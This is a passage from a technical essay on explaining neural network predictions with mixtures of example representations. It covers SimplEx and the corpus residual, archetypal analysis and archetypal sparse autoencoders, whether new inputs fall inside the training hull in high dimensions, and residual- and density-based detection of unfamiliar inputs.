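They offer two explanations. The theorem requires the whole training set, and a corpus is only part of it. The theorem also assumes that training ended at a point where the gradient of the loss is exactly zero, which rarely happens with deep networks.

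The cancer network may have done so much worse because the formula divides by 2λ, which multiplies any error in the average by 50,000 for that network but only by 5 for the digit classifier. Because R² squares the errors, this difference alone could make the cancer score 100 million times worse, though the actual gap was about nine million.

The comparison shows that the theorem explains predictions poorly when the corpus is small, a use it was not designed for. It doesn't show how well the theorem works with a full training set and a network that meets its conditions. The large λ also lowered the digit classifier's accuracy from more than 99% without the penalty to 94–96%, so the digit scores for all the methods describe a weaker network than people would normally use.

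Influence functions also serve a different purpose. They estimate how a prediction would change if a training example were removed. Crabbé and colleagues turned these estimates into mixture weights for the most helpful references, but the resulting mixtures matched the digits' representations poorly.

### One representation, many explanations

The nearest point ĥ is unique, but its weights are guaranteed to be unique only if the references meet the condition described earlier, called *affine independence*. At most 51 references can meet it here. With 1,000 references, every point strictly inside the hull has infinitely many sets of weights.

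To see why, we can write such a point as a mixture in which every reference has some positive weight, which is always possible inside the hull. Since the references are not affinely independent, we can raise some weights and lower others so that the changes cancel and the mixture still gives the same point. If the changes are small enough, all the weights remain positive. The 1,000 weights have to satisfy one equation for their sum and 50 for the coordinates of the point, so there are at least 949 independent ways to change the explanation without changing the representation.

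If h is outside the hull, ĥ is on the hull's surface, and the weights are unique as long as the references on that face are affinely independent. Those references may not be independent in these networks, because the last hidden layer sets negative numbers to zero. Many references can then have an exact zero in the same coordinate, which puts them on the same flat face.

All these sets of weights give the same ĥ, the same residual and the same output, so we can't use those quantities to choose between explanations. Which one we get depends on the algorithm. If we add the reference D = (2, 2) to the example in the plane, SimplEx starts with four equal weights, raises those of B, C and D at the same rate, and ends with about a third on each. Putting all the weight on D, or half on B and half on C, would be just as accurate. With a limit of K = 1, only D would remain.

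This matters if a doctor uses the references to decide whether to trust a prediction. Suppose the network was right about patients B and C but wrong about D. B and C together describe the new patient's representation as well as D alone does, but only the explanation using D would give the doctor a reason to doubt the prediction.

A small K narrows the choice of weights but doesn't always make it unique. The center of a square is the midpoint of both pairs of opposite corners, so even K = 2 leaves two answers. Crabbé and colleagues also mention building the corpus one example at a time and skipping any example whose representation is an affine combination of those already chosen. This guarantees unique weights but limits the corpus to 51 examples here. Their hull can be much smaller than that of 1,000 examples, so some new inputs will be harder to match.

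### Learning the references as extremes

Another option is to learn a small set of references from the data. *Archetypal analysis*, which Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced in 1994, looks for a few extreme points, or *archetypes*, whose mixtures approximate a whole data set. The archetypes must themselves be mixtures of data points, as *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (2025) explains. If the rows of a matrix X are the data points, the method minimizes

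‖X − S(TX)‖²,

the sum of the squared errors over all entries. Every row of S and T must consist of non-negative numbers that sum to one. The rows of TX are the archetypes, and each row of S contains one data point's weights on them.

Archetypes that are far apart have a larger hull and can cover more of the data. But they are mixtures of data points, so they can't leave the data's hull, and they tend to settle near its corners. *Archetypal Analysis for Machine Learning* (Mørup and Hansen, 2010) describes this as estimating the data's "principal convex hull". Clustering, by contrast, usually represents the data with typical points and assigns each data point to just one of them.

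Archetypes work best when the data have corners. In the toy network, the inputs lie on a circle of radius 1, and three evenly spaced archetypes leave some inputs 0.5 outside the triangle they form. Six archetypes reduce this largest distance to 0.13 and twelve to 0.03, but no finite number reduces it to zero.

An early application to neural networks was *Unsupervised Learning of Artistic Styles with Archetypal Style Analysis* (2018). It describes the style of a painting with 4,096 numbers derived from five layers of an image classifier. It typically learns 32 to 256 archetypal styles from a large collection of paintings and then represents the style of a new image as a mixture of them.

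In *Explaining Latent Representations of Neural Networks with Archetypal Analysis*, Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues (2026) analyzed trained networks layer by layer on several classification tasks. The networks were convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They report that the archetypes were robust and independent of the dataset. Each layer's archetypes give an overview of its representations, and an input's weights show where it falls among them. The method doesn't require choosing a corpus. Before the last hidden layer, though, the weights describe the representation but not necessarily the prediction.

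Unique weights are also easier to get with few archetypes. In *The Polytopal Neural Network*, Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues (2026) prove that the weights of the nearest mixture are unique if the archetypes are linearly independent, which requires no more archetypes than dimensions. (Affine independence allows one more.) This guarantee applies to a given set of archetypes. The archetypes themselves can differ between runs, because minimizing over S and T together is not a convex problem and a search can stop at different solutions.

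### Archetypes in sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study large models often use *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), which rebuild each representation from a few entries, called atoms, in a large learned dictionary. Atoms can normally point in any direction, and each atom in use has a positive coefficient.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found that these dictionaries are unstable. They trained the same SAE several times with different random seeds, matched the atoms across runs as closely as possible, and averaged the cosine similarity of the matched pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, the widely used TopK SAE scored only 0.54.

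Their solution, the archetypal SAE, uses half of archetypal analysis. Every atom must be a mixture of real representations, so it lies in the hull of the data. The coefficients, however, don't have to sum to one, so they aren't mixture weights. The reconstructions therefore lie in the data's *cone*, which contains every point of the hull scaled by any non-negative factor. In the example in the plane, ¾B + ¾C gives exactly (3, 3), a point that no mixture can reach. The coefficients sum to 1.5, so if we combined the outputs of B and C with the same coefficients, we would count the readout's bias one and a half times.

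The relaxed version of the method lets the atoms leave the data's hull too. DINOv2 produces more than 250 million token representations in one pass through the ImageNet training images, which is too many to optimize over, so Fel and colleagues replaced them with 32,000 cluster centers. Each center is an average, so the centers' hull is smaller than the data's hull and misses its extremes. To make up for this, the relaxed version adds a small correction vector to each atom, with a cap on its length. The correction can move an atom outside the centers' hull, and nothing keeps it inside the full data's hull.

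With 2,000 atoms on DINOv2, the relaxed version rebuilt the representations about as well as TopK and was much more stable:

| Method | R² | Stability | Distance of atoms from real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.895 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.893 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Convex NMF, an older factorization method | 0.555 | 0.93 | 0.09 |

The last column is one minus the average cosine similarity between an atom and the closest real representation. Low values are partly due to initialization, since the atoms start as mixtures of cluster centers. Initialization may also explain some of the stability. In the published code, each atom starts at one of the centers, so if different runs used the same centers, they also started from the same dictionary.

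Two other tests are less open to this objection. In the first, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and tested whether they could identify the objects from single atoms. Averaged over twelve such datasets, accuracy on DINOv2 was 81% for TopK, 95% for the strict archetypal version and 94% for the relaxed one. The relaxation improves reconstruction, but it did not improve accuracy on this task.

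The second test measured how well the atoms line up with the directions a classifier's readout uses. With 32,000 atoms on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the average alignment was 0.17 for TopK, 0.40 for the strict version and 0.56 for the version with the loosest cap. But with only 512 atoms, the loosest version scored 0.12, lower than TopK.

### Adding several mixtures together

A single mixture may be the wrong model for a representation that combines several independent attributes. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose that DINOv2 represents a patch of an image as a *sum* of mixtures. One mixture might place the patch near "rabbit" among the animals, another near "brown" among the colors and a third near "fluffy" among the textures. In symbols,

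h = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ,

where each m is a mixture of the archetypes in one group, and only a few of the many groups are active at a time. The set of all sums that take one point from each of several hulls is their *Minkowski sum*, so the researchers call this the Minkowski representation hypothesis.

A square, for example, is the Minkowski sum of a horizontal segment with the archetypes "left" and "right" and a vertical segment with the archetypes "bottom" and "top". As we saw, the square's center can be described as a mixture of the four corners in several ways. With these two groups, it can be described as a sum in only one way, as half left and half right, plus half bottom and half top.

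A Minkowski sum of convex hulls is also convex, so a single mixture of its corners can still describe any point in it. But a single mixture can require far more references than separate mixtures for each group. Three groups of ten archetypes contain 30 vectors in total, while their sum can have as many as 1,000 corners.

The hypothesis would also change how we explain an output. With an affine readout, the logits would be the sum of each group's mixture of effects, plus a single bias. These effects are partial because "brown" is not a complete input and has no output of its own to average. SimplEx, by contrast, gives a weighted average of the outputs for whole patients or images.

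The main theoretical argument comes from attention, the operation a transformer uses to move information between tokens. An attention head's output is always a mixture, because the head averages one vector per token using softmax weights. The layer then applies a linear map to each head's output and adds the results, which gives a point in a Minkowski sum.

This is exact for the output of a single attention layer, but it doesn't establish the full hypothesis. The vectors that a head averages change from image to image, but the hypothesis requires a fixed set of archetypes. The residual stream also contains the output of earlier layers and of nonlinear layers that don't average anything.

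Fel and colleagues looked for signs of this structure in DINOv2's last layer, using ImageNet photographs:

- Straight lines between two tokens' representations quickly moved away from the real data, while paths that hopped between neighboring representations stayed close to it.
- Archetypal analysis with only about ten archetypes per image rebuilt the tokens with a smaller error than an SAE.
- Archetypes tended to be active together in distinct groups.

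They call this evidence preliminary, and each result has other possible explanations. Paths that hop between real representations will stay near the data if the data form almost any curved shape. Ten archetypes fitted to the 261 tokens of one image have an easier task than a dictionary that must work for all images. Archetypal analysis uses a single mixture, so its success is little evidence that a sum of several mixtures is needed. The grouping of archetypes is the result most specific to the hypothesis, but groups could also form because some visual features often occur together.

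Even if the hypothesis is right, a layer's representations may not reveal which groups of archetypes produced them. Fel and colleagues prove that different collections of hulls can have the same Minkowski sum. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments and also of two triangles pointing in opposite directions. They suggest using the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers to find out which decomposition the network uses.

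## Whether new inputs fall inside the hull

SimplEx's R² scores near 1 show that new representations lay close to the corpus's hull, but not that any lay inside it. In a 50-dimensional space, almost none were likely to fall inside.

Researchers have debated this question using the terms *interpolation* and *extrapolation*. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as predicting for an input inside the hull of the training examples or on its edge, and extrapolation as predicting for any other input. They concluded that interpolation almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions, for both raw data and learned representations.

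### Why hulls miss almost everything in high dimensions

A point is outside a hull if it lies farther out in some direction than every reference point. In the plane example, (3, 3) lies farther toward the upper right than A, B or C. Extra dimensions provide more directions in which a new point can be the most extreme, and the direction from the center of the data to the new point is usually one of them.

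Suppose each of 50 latent numbers is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. A new point then lies about √50, or 7.1, from the center. The references' positions along the line toward that point follow a standard normal distribution, and the largest of 1,000 such positions is usually a little over 3, so the new point is far outside the hull. We would need more than a trillion references to expect one to reach 7.1 in that direction, and even then the hull might not contain the point.

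The same idea gives an exact bound for points spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. If a point x is in the hull, at least one reference v must reach at least as far as x in x's direction. This happens only if x lies in the smaller ball whose diameter is the line segment from the center to v. Each smaller ball has a radius of at most ½, so it fills at most 1/2ᵈ of the large one. The smaller balls for N references together cover the hull, so the hull fills at most N/2ᵈ of the large ball, and the chance that a new point lands in it is at most N/2ᵈ.

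| Dimensions | References needed for an even chance (at least) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 512 |
| 20 | 520,000 |
| 30 | 540 million |
| 50 | 560 trillion |
| 64 | 9 quintillion |

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains the effect by noting that most of a high-dimensional shape's volume lies near its boundary. In a 64-dimensional ball, for example, 96% of the volume is in the outer 5% of the radius. So even a test example from the same distribution as the training data usually requires extrapolation.

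Balestriero and colleagues rely on a theorem that they attribute to Bárány and Füredi (1988), also about points spread evenly through a ball. They state that when d is large, a new point is almost surely outside the hull if N is below 2^(d/2)/d and almost surely inside if N is above it. The first half is right, but the second can't be. In 50 dimensions the threshold is about 670,000, yet the hull of a million references would fill at most a billionth of the ball, so a new point would almost always fall outside it.

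The original theorem concerns whether *all* N points lie outside the hull of the others. Each of the N points could fall inside, so at least one is likely to do so at a much smaller N than the hull needs to be likely to contain a particular new point. This is why the exponent is d/2 rather than d. Correcting the mistake strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion, because the number of references needed grows at least as fast as 2ᵈ.

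### Which dimension counts

Natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, but that alone may not keep the number of samples needed small. In simulations by Balestriero and colleagues, when the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, embedding that subspace in a larger space did not change the number of samples needed. But when the data lay on a one-dimensional curve that bent through d dimensions, the number grew exponentially with d, even though one coordinate was enough to specify a point's position on the curve.

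Whether new inputs fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest *flat* space that contains the data. The toy network from the first section is an extreme case because a single angle describes each input, but the representations lie on a circle, so the representation of a new angle falls outside the hull however many angles the corpus contains.

Balestriero and colleagues then turned to real images and a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on ImageNet. Its latent representations have 512 numbers. They kept 10, 20 or 30 of these, chosen at random, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images:

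| Dataset | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The shares inside the hull could not be higher with all 512 numbers. A mixture that matches a point on all the numbers also matches it on any 30 of them, so dropping numbers can move a point into the hull but can't move it out.

Training the network did not reliably bring new images inside the hull. With 30 numbers per image, a ResNet-18 with random weights had 0% of the MNIST and CIFAR images inside and 3% of the ImageNet images. Random projections of the raw pixels to 30 numbers put more images inside than either network on CIFAR (15%) and ImageNet (22%). The trained network had the highest share only on MNIST, where the results varied widely with the choice of numbers (14% ± 12).

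### How far outside the test images lie

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, used every coordinate and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images on which the ResNet was trained. Every test image was outside the training set's hull, both in the 64 numbers of the last hidden layer and in the 4,096 numbers that the last pooling layer condenses to those 64.

Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, consider the objection that this is merely an effect of high dimension. They reply that the layer has only 64 dimensions, while the training set has 50,000 images. But 64 dimensions is still high. If 50,000 points were spread evenly through a 64-dimensional ball, their hull would fill less than three parts in a quadrillion of the ball's volume. We would therefore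 expect a count of zero from most data with that many dimensions, and we learn little about this network from it.

Their other reply is that the distances are not negligible, which is a more informative claim. In the 64-dimensional layer, the distances formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Yousefzadeh's later paper on the same layer gives figures for individual images, along with the distance to the nearest decision boundary, where the predicted class changes:

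| Image | Distance to hull | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|
| First test image, a cat | 0.508 | 2.546 |
| Second test image | 0.845 | 2.494 |
| Second test image, altered to fool the network | 0.640 | 0.0001 |
| Bird between parallel wires | 2.143 | 0.3745 |
| The same bird with the wires removed | 0.605 | 1.225 |

The distance to the nearest boundary is a useful scale for the distance to the hull, because the raw distances would change if we multiplied all the layer's numbers by a constant. The cat is five times as far from the nearest boundary as from the hull. The hull is closer than the boundary for 78.3% of all test images.

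All five images are outside the hull, so we can't use membership to tell which of them are unusual. Distance from the hull is more useful for the bird image. Yousefzadeh notes that no training image had similar wires, and removing the wires from the bird image reduced its distance by more than two thirds. But altering the second image changed the network's prediction to "airplane" while moving the representation closer to the hull, so a small distance is not always reassuring. Yousefzadeh found the same movement toward the hull with standard methods of making such adversarial images.

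Yousefzadeh and Mollick report that the distance from test images to the hull in pixel space ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter and averaged 10%. The diameter was 13,621, so the average distance was about 1,360, a little over a quarter of the average distance between two training images (4,838).

To find out how much of this is due to dimension alone, Yousefzadeh compared real images with random ones. Random images also fell outside the hull of other random images, but much farther from it than real images did. For images with shuffled pixels, the paper describes the difference as "orders of magnitude". This is impossible, because opposite corners of pixel space are only about 14,100 apart, or ten times the average distance from real images to the hull. Uniformly random images lie about 4,080 from their average, which is in the hull, so they are at most about three times as far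 from the hull as real images are. The comparison still supports the main point that images normally fall outside the hull in high dimensions and that their closeness to it depends on structure that the test and training images share.

Yousefzadeh and Mollick also examined a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. Only 54% of its test examples were outside the hull, and those were on average 1.5% of the diameter away. They suggest that deep networks outperform simpler models on images but not on the FICO data because images require more extrapolation. Comparing two datasets can't establish this, since images and credit records differ in many other ways.

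### Outside the hull but close to it

Crabbé and colleagues could have obtained their near-perfect reconstruction scores even if no new inputs fell inside the hull. A point barely outside the hull still counts as outside, but R² stays close to 1 as long as the reconstruction errors are small relative to the variance of the data being reconstructed.

Suppose a representation has 50 independent, normally distributed numbers. The first five have a standard deviation of 10, and the other 45 have a standard deviation of 0.1. The total variance is 5 × 100 + 45 × 0.01, or about 500. A mixture that matches the first five numbers exactly and does no better than chance on the rest has an expected squared error of at most 0.9, so its R² is at least 0.998.

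Stretching the 45 narrow directions by a factor of 100 doesn't change whether a new point is inside the hull, because any mixture of the original points becomes the same mixture of the stretched points. After stretching, all 50 numbers have a standard deviation of 10, so the data form the round cloud from the earlier example, and practically every new point is outside the hull of 1,000 references. Narrow directions therefore matter as much as broad ones for membership, although they add almost nothing to the reconstruction error.

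Trained networks could easily produce representations of this kind, and the leveling off of SimplEx's scores at K = 5 is consistent with this. The hull test also becomes less useful as the number of dimensions grows. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a review of methods for simulating atoms, warns that in high dimensions the test classifies most points as out-of-distribution, which makes it poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The corpus residual avoids this problem because it can be small or large for points outside the hull.

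### Fewer coordinates, and more points inside

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the mathematics of high dimensions but argues that Balestriero and colleagues looked for interpolation in the wrong space. The joint activity of a layer's many neurons may depend on only a few underlying quantities. If so, the hull should be defined in terms of those quantities.

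Bonnasse-Gahot trained multilayer perceptrons and convolutional networks to classify images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The last hidden layer of each classifier produced 128 numbers, and Bonnasse-Gahot trained an *autoencoder* on those numbers for each classifier. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses its input to a few coordinates (here 2, 4, 8 or 16), and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from them. Bonnasse-Gahot then replaced the 128 numbers with the decoder's reconstruction and measured how accurately the unchanged final layer classified test images.

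Eight coordinates, and sometimes four, were enough to maintain the classifier's accuracy. More accurate classifiers needed fewer coordinates. On artificial data with a known number of underlying dimensions, the method recovered that number.

With up to eight coordinates, almost all test images were inside the hull of the training images' coordinates, but with 16, about half were. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that these networks interpolate under Balestriero and colleagues' own definition.

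A simple picture in the paper shows how a point can be inside the hull of the training inputs but outside the hull of their hidden representations. Two neurons respond to a quantity that varies along a line, and each responds most strongly at a different place. If two points on the line are the training examples, their hull is the segment between them. Plotting one neuron's activity against the other's turns the line into a curve. The hull of the two examples is now the straight chord joining them, and the points in between lie on the curve, outside that hull.

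In the toy network, suppose the known inputs are 0° and 90°, represented as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new input is 45°, the angle halfway between them. The new input's representation is (0.71, 0.71), which is 0.29 away from the equal mixture of the known representations, (0.5, 0.5).

Suppose the readout adds the two numbers. It returns 1 for each known input, so their average output is 1, but it returns 1.41 for the new one. The readout is linear, so it has the mixing property in the network's own space. But the step from angle to representation is curved, so the average output can be wrong even for a new input inside the hull of angles.

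Bonnasse-Gahot's decoder is also nonlinear, so a point inside the hull of the coordinates need not decode to a point inside the hull of the representations. With an affine decoder it would, because a mixture of coordinates would decode to the same mixture of representations. The result therefore doesn't support rebuilding a representation as a weighted average of known ones. It might support averaging the autoencoder's coordinates instead, but then a mixture of coordinates would have to produce the same mixture of outputs after passing through both the decoder and the readout, which the accuracy test doesn't show.

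Another problem is that the share of test images inside the hull depends heavily on how many coordinates the experimenter chooses. With the same classifiers and test images, almost 100% were inside with eight coordinates and about 50% with 16, even though both preserved the accuracy. Two coordinates were too few to preserve it, yet almost every test image was still inside. With a single coordinate, a new point is inside unless it is above the largest training value or below the smallest, however badly that coordinate describes the data.

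It isn't surprising that so few coordinates preserve the accuracy, because the predicted class depends only on the nine differences between the first logit and the other nine. A linear map from the 128 numbers to these differences would preserve the accuracy exactly and also preserve mixtures. Counting how many test images fall inside the hull of the training images' nine differences would bear more directly on explanation by examples, because for any image inside, some mixture of training images would reproduce its probabilities exactly, even if the underlying representations differed.

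*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both sides of this debate are probably right, in that most predictions are close to interpolation on a curved surface but are extrapolation relative to the hull. For the mixing question, though, the hull that matters is the one in the network's representation space, because a weighted average of representations is a point in that space.

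### Distance predicts errors better than membership

Bonnasse-Gahot also tested whether a classifier is more likely to label an image correctly when the image is inside the hull. The experiments used the 16-coordinate autoencoders because, with them, about half the test images were inside the hull. A logistic regression predicted whether the classifier was correct based on whether the image was inside the hull, its distance to the nearest training image, and the interaction between the two.

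Distance to a training image was the main predictor of whether an image was classified correctly. Correctly classified images were closer on average, both inside and outside the hull. For the perceptrons trained on MNIST, being inside the hull also helped, but this effect was unreliable across the other networks and datasets. The distance pattern also held in the original 128 numbers and was stronger in better classifiers. The perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly, were an exception for some measures of distance.

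One of those measures was the distance to the nearest training image *of the correct class*. This can't serve as a warning in practice, because computing it requires knowing the correct class.

The distance to the nearest training image also differs from the corpus residual. In the plane example, the average of A, B and C has a residual of zero, but its nearest reference is 1.89 away. The point (−0.1, −0.1) is outside the triangle, and its residual and its distance to the nearest reference, A, are both 0.14. Bonnasse-Gahot's results suggest that a classifier would be more reliable at the second point. The study didn't include the residual, so we can't judge from it how well the residual predicts errors. A user of SimplEx who wants a warning about unfamiliar inputs should therefore check the distance to the nearest reference as well, because the references in a mixture may all be far away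 even when the residual is zero.

### Measurements on larger models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted how many new inputs fall inside the training hull of a large model's representations. The number would probably be close to zero, unless the representations occupied a flat space of few dimensions. The hull of even ten trillion references would fill less than a millionth of a 64-dimensional ball, and large models use thousands of dimensions. The distribution of distances to the hull would be more informative, but it also seems to be missing.

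Recent work on larger models has measured related quantities instead. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) detected unfamiliar images by their distance to the nearest neighbors in DINOv2's representations. In one test with fine-grained categories, a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 17% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 30% for a method based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Distances can therefore remain useful in a large model, but nearest-neighbor distances don't measure how closely a mixture could match a new image.

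*A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026) evaluates scores that estimate, from a model's latent features, how far an atom's surroundings are from the training data. The researchers tested how well these scores ranked errors in predicted forces, using 28,406 structures from the same source as the training data and 27,488 from outside it. An ensemble of three models ranked the errors better than any score did, but it needs three evaluations instead of one.

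*Mochi* (2026) measures how close class averages, rather than new inputs, are to the hull of the other classes' averages in the embeddings of AnyGraph, a model for graph data. Several were very close. This can hurt classification. If a class's score is the dot product of its average with the input's representation, a class whose average is inside the hull of the others can never have the highest score on its own, because its score is always a weighted average of theirs.

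*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) comes closest to testing hulls in a language model. It examined archetypal SAEs on a vision model and on Pythia-160m, a small language model. Removing the constraint that ties the dictionary's atoms to the data's hull improved the reconstructions. It also made the dictionaries more stable across runs, as long as they still started from cluster centers, so the constraint was not the source of the stability that Fel and colleagues reported.

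## What happens to the approximation outside the hull

When a new representation h lies outside the corpus's hull, as nearly all do in high dimensions, SimplEx decomposes the nearest mixture ĥ instead. The weighted average of the references' outputs then equals the readout's output at ĥ, which can differ from the network's output for the new input. Crabbé and colleagues prove that the corpus residual bounds this difference.

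### A bound on the error

With an affine readout y = Ah + b, the bias cancels when we subtract one output from the other:

l(h) − l(ĥ) = A(h − ĥ).

The *operator norm* of A, written ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which A can stretch any vector. The length of h − ĥ is the corpus residual r, so

‖l(h) − l(ĥ)‖ ≤ ‖A‖ · r.

Suppose the references are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the new point is (2, 2). The nearest point of the triangle is (1, 1), so the residual is 1.41. If a readout has a single output, its operator norm is the length of its vector of coefficients, which is √10 for 3h₁ − h₂ and √2 for the other two readouts here:

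| Readout | True output, at (2, 2) | Approximation, at (1, 1) | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3h₁ − h₂ | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4.47 |
| h₁ + h₂ | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| h₁ − h₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The mixture misses the new point by the vector (1, 1). The readout h₁ + h₂ is most sensitive in that direction, so its error reaches the bound, while h₁ − h₂ does not change in that direction, so its error is zero. The error can therefore be large when the residual is large, but it need not be.

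Anyone who runs SimplEx has both h and the readout, so they can compute the outputs at h and ĥ and compare them. The residual is more useful for guarantees. For example, if it is smaller than the distance from h to the nearest decision boundary, the network must predict the same class at ĥ as at h, because the line between them is too short to reach a boundary. This condition holds for most test images in Yousefzadeh's CIFAR-10 classifier, but not for the bird between parallel wires.

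*What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (Sun, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) extends the bound to probabilities. Two probability vectors produced by the ordinary softmax are never farther apart than their logits, so ‖A‖ · r also limits the error in the probabilities. But no two probability vectors are more than √2 (about 1.41) apart, so the bound is uninformative once ‖A‖ · r exceeds that.

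### A faithful description of a wrong prediction

The bound compares two outputs of the same network and does not involve the correct answer. The residual therefore limits how poorly a mixture can approximate the network's prediction, even though the prediction itself may be wrong by more than the bound.

In an example from *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), a network learns to predict sin x from values of x between −π and π. If its input is x itself, it has to extrapolate for values beyond π. If its input is the pair (sin x, cos x) instead, every x lands on the same circle as the training data, so the network only has to interpolate.

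Suppose the corpus contains x = π/2 and the new input is 5π/2, which has the same sine and cosine. The network treats the two inputs identically, so the residual is zero and the mixture reproduces the output exactly. That output is correct if the quantity to predict is sin x. If it is x itself, the residual is still zero, but the network returns about 1.57 when the right answer is 7.85.

*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* advises doctors to be more skeptical of predictions with large residuals, because these come from regions where the network extrapolates. The bound can't justify this advice, because the advice is about wrong predictions. Justifying it requires evidence that inputs with large residuals get worse predictions. Bonnasse-Gahot found such a pattern, but for the distance to the nearest training image rather than the residual.

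### Picking out British patients

Crabbé and colleagues tested whether the residual can detect patients from another country. They trained a network on American prostate-cancer patients and imagined a hospital using it in the United Kingdom, where the patients in their data were generally older and at earlier clinical stages. They mixed 100 American and 100 British test patients, rebuilt each one from a corpus of American patients, and sorted all 200 by residual, largest first. They then counted the British patients as they went down the list.

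Crabbé and colleagues compared this list with four others. Two ranked patients by the reconstruction errors of the nearest-neighbor methods, using seven neighbors because that number had given the best approximations. One was in random order, and the last was an ideal list with all the British patients at the top. Over ten repetitions, SimplEx found the British patients more reliably than the nearest-neighbor methods. It fell short of the ideal list, and they attribute this gap to American patients who resembled British ones.

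Unlike its advantage in reconstruction, SimplEx's advantage here was not inevitable, because searching the whole hull reduces the error for both groups, and detection depends on the gap between them. A similar test used a network trained on handwritten digits and mixed 100 new digits with 100 handwritten letters, and SimplEx did no better than the nearest-neighbor methods. It did best in a third test, with 1,000 artificial time series like the training data and 1,000 that oscillated because one coefficient had the opposite sign.

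These tests show that a shift between populations can show up in the residuals. But a model can still predict correctly for an unfamiliar British patient, and the researchers did not report whether predictions were worse for the patients with the largest residuals. They also found that the two medical datasets record tumor grades inconsistently, partly because some patients' data followed a different convention. If those inconsistencies differ between the countries, the residuals may reflect differences in record-keeping as well as differences between patients. The researchers warn against any medical use of their models.

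The paper also describes two British patients whom the network misclassified. For one, an American and a British corpus each produced a mixture mostly of patients the network had also misclassified. The other, described earlier, is the patient for whom the American corpus was reassuring and only the British one gave reason for doubt. In both cases the warning came from the reference patients' known outcomes, which bear on whether a prediction is right, and not from the residual.

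The two cases show that a mixture can contain a useful warning, but not how reliable such warnings are, because Crabbé and colleagues chose both patients from among the misclassified. Suppose a network is wrong about 15% of patients, and misclassified references dominate the mixture for 80% of those patients but also for 30% of the others. Only 32% of the warnings would point to a real mistake. A proper test would count the warnings for all British patients and check whether combining them with the network's own confidence predicts mistakes better than confidence alone.

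### Using density instead of distance to the hull

The residual can be zero even when every reference is far away. Sun and colleagues use a *latent density* instead. They compare the new representation with each training representation using a kernel, which gives a similarity score that falls as the distance grows. They then average the scores. If the average is lower than that of every training example, they flag the input as unfamiliar.

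We apply this to the three references above with the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance. The lowest density at any reference is 0.385, which we use as the threshold.

| New point | Residual | Density | Flagged as unfamiliar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.368 | Yes |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.14 | 0.403 | No |
| (2, 2) | 1.41 | 0.096 | Yes |

The point (1, 1) is in the hull, but it is 1.41 away from every reference. The point (−0.1, −0.1) is outside the hull but very close to (0, 0).

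Sun and colleagues also sort the remaining suspicious inputs, using labeled validation examples. An input is a *boundary* case if it lies near correctly classified examples of a class other than the predicted one. It is a *likely error* if it lies near examples that the network wrongly assigned to the predicted class.

They tested the method on two datasets. Dirty-MNIST combines ordinary digits with artificial ambiguous ones and adds pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Dirty-CIFAR-10 does the same with photographs and uses handwritten digits as the unfamiliar inputs. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct (precision) with the share of cases found (recall), and its maximum is 1:

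| Dataset | Unfamiliar | Boundary | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-MNIST | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Dirty-CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The method detected unfamiliar inputs perfectly mostly because the task was easy. Two standard outlier detectors also separated the clothing from the digits almost perfectly. The method's 92% precision in flagging likely errors on Dirty-MNIST was measured on a set in which half the predictions were wrong. If only 5% were wrong and the method flagged right and wrong predictions at the same rates as before, its precision would fall to about 37%.

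The network's own uncertainty is not always a good substitute. Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how much predictions vary when units are switched off at random, placed some of the clothing pictures among its most certain cases. An ensemble of separately trained networks did much better, and nearly all of the most uncertain 5% of its predictions were for clothing.

### Other ways to measure unfamiliarity

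The corpus residual weights every direction in latent space equally. An error of 0.5 counts the same in a direction where the data have a standard deviation of 10 as in one where they have a standard deviation of 0.1, although it is extreme only in the second. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this by measuring each direction relative to the spread of the data. *ReMaD* (2026) describes the usual version, which takes the distance from a new representation to the nearest class average in the last hidden layer. This version assumes that each class forms one cluster and that all the clusters have the same shape. Unlike nearest-neighbor methods, it doesn't need to compare each new input with every stored example, which can take a lot of computation with a large dataset.

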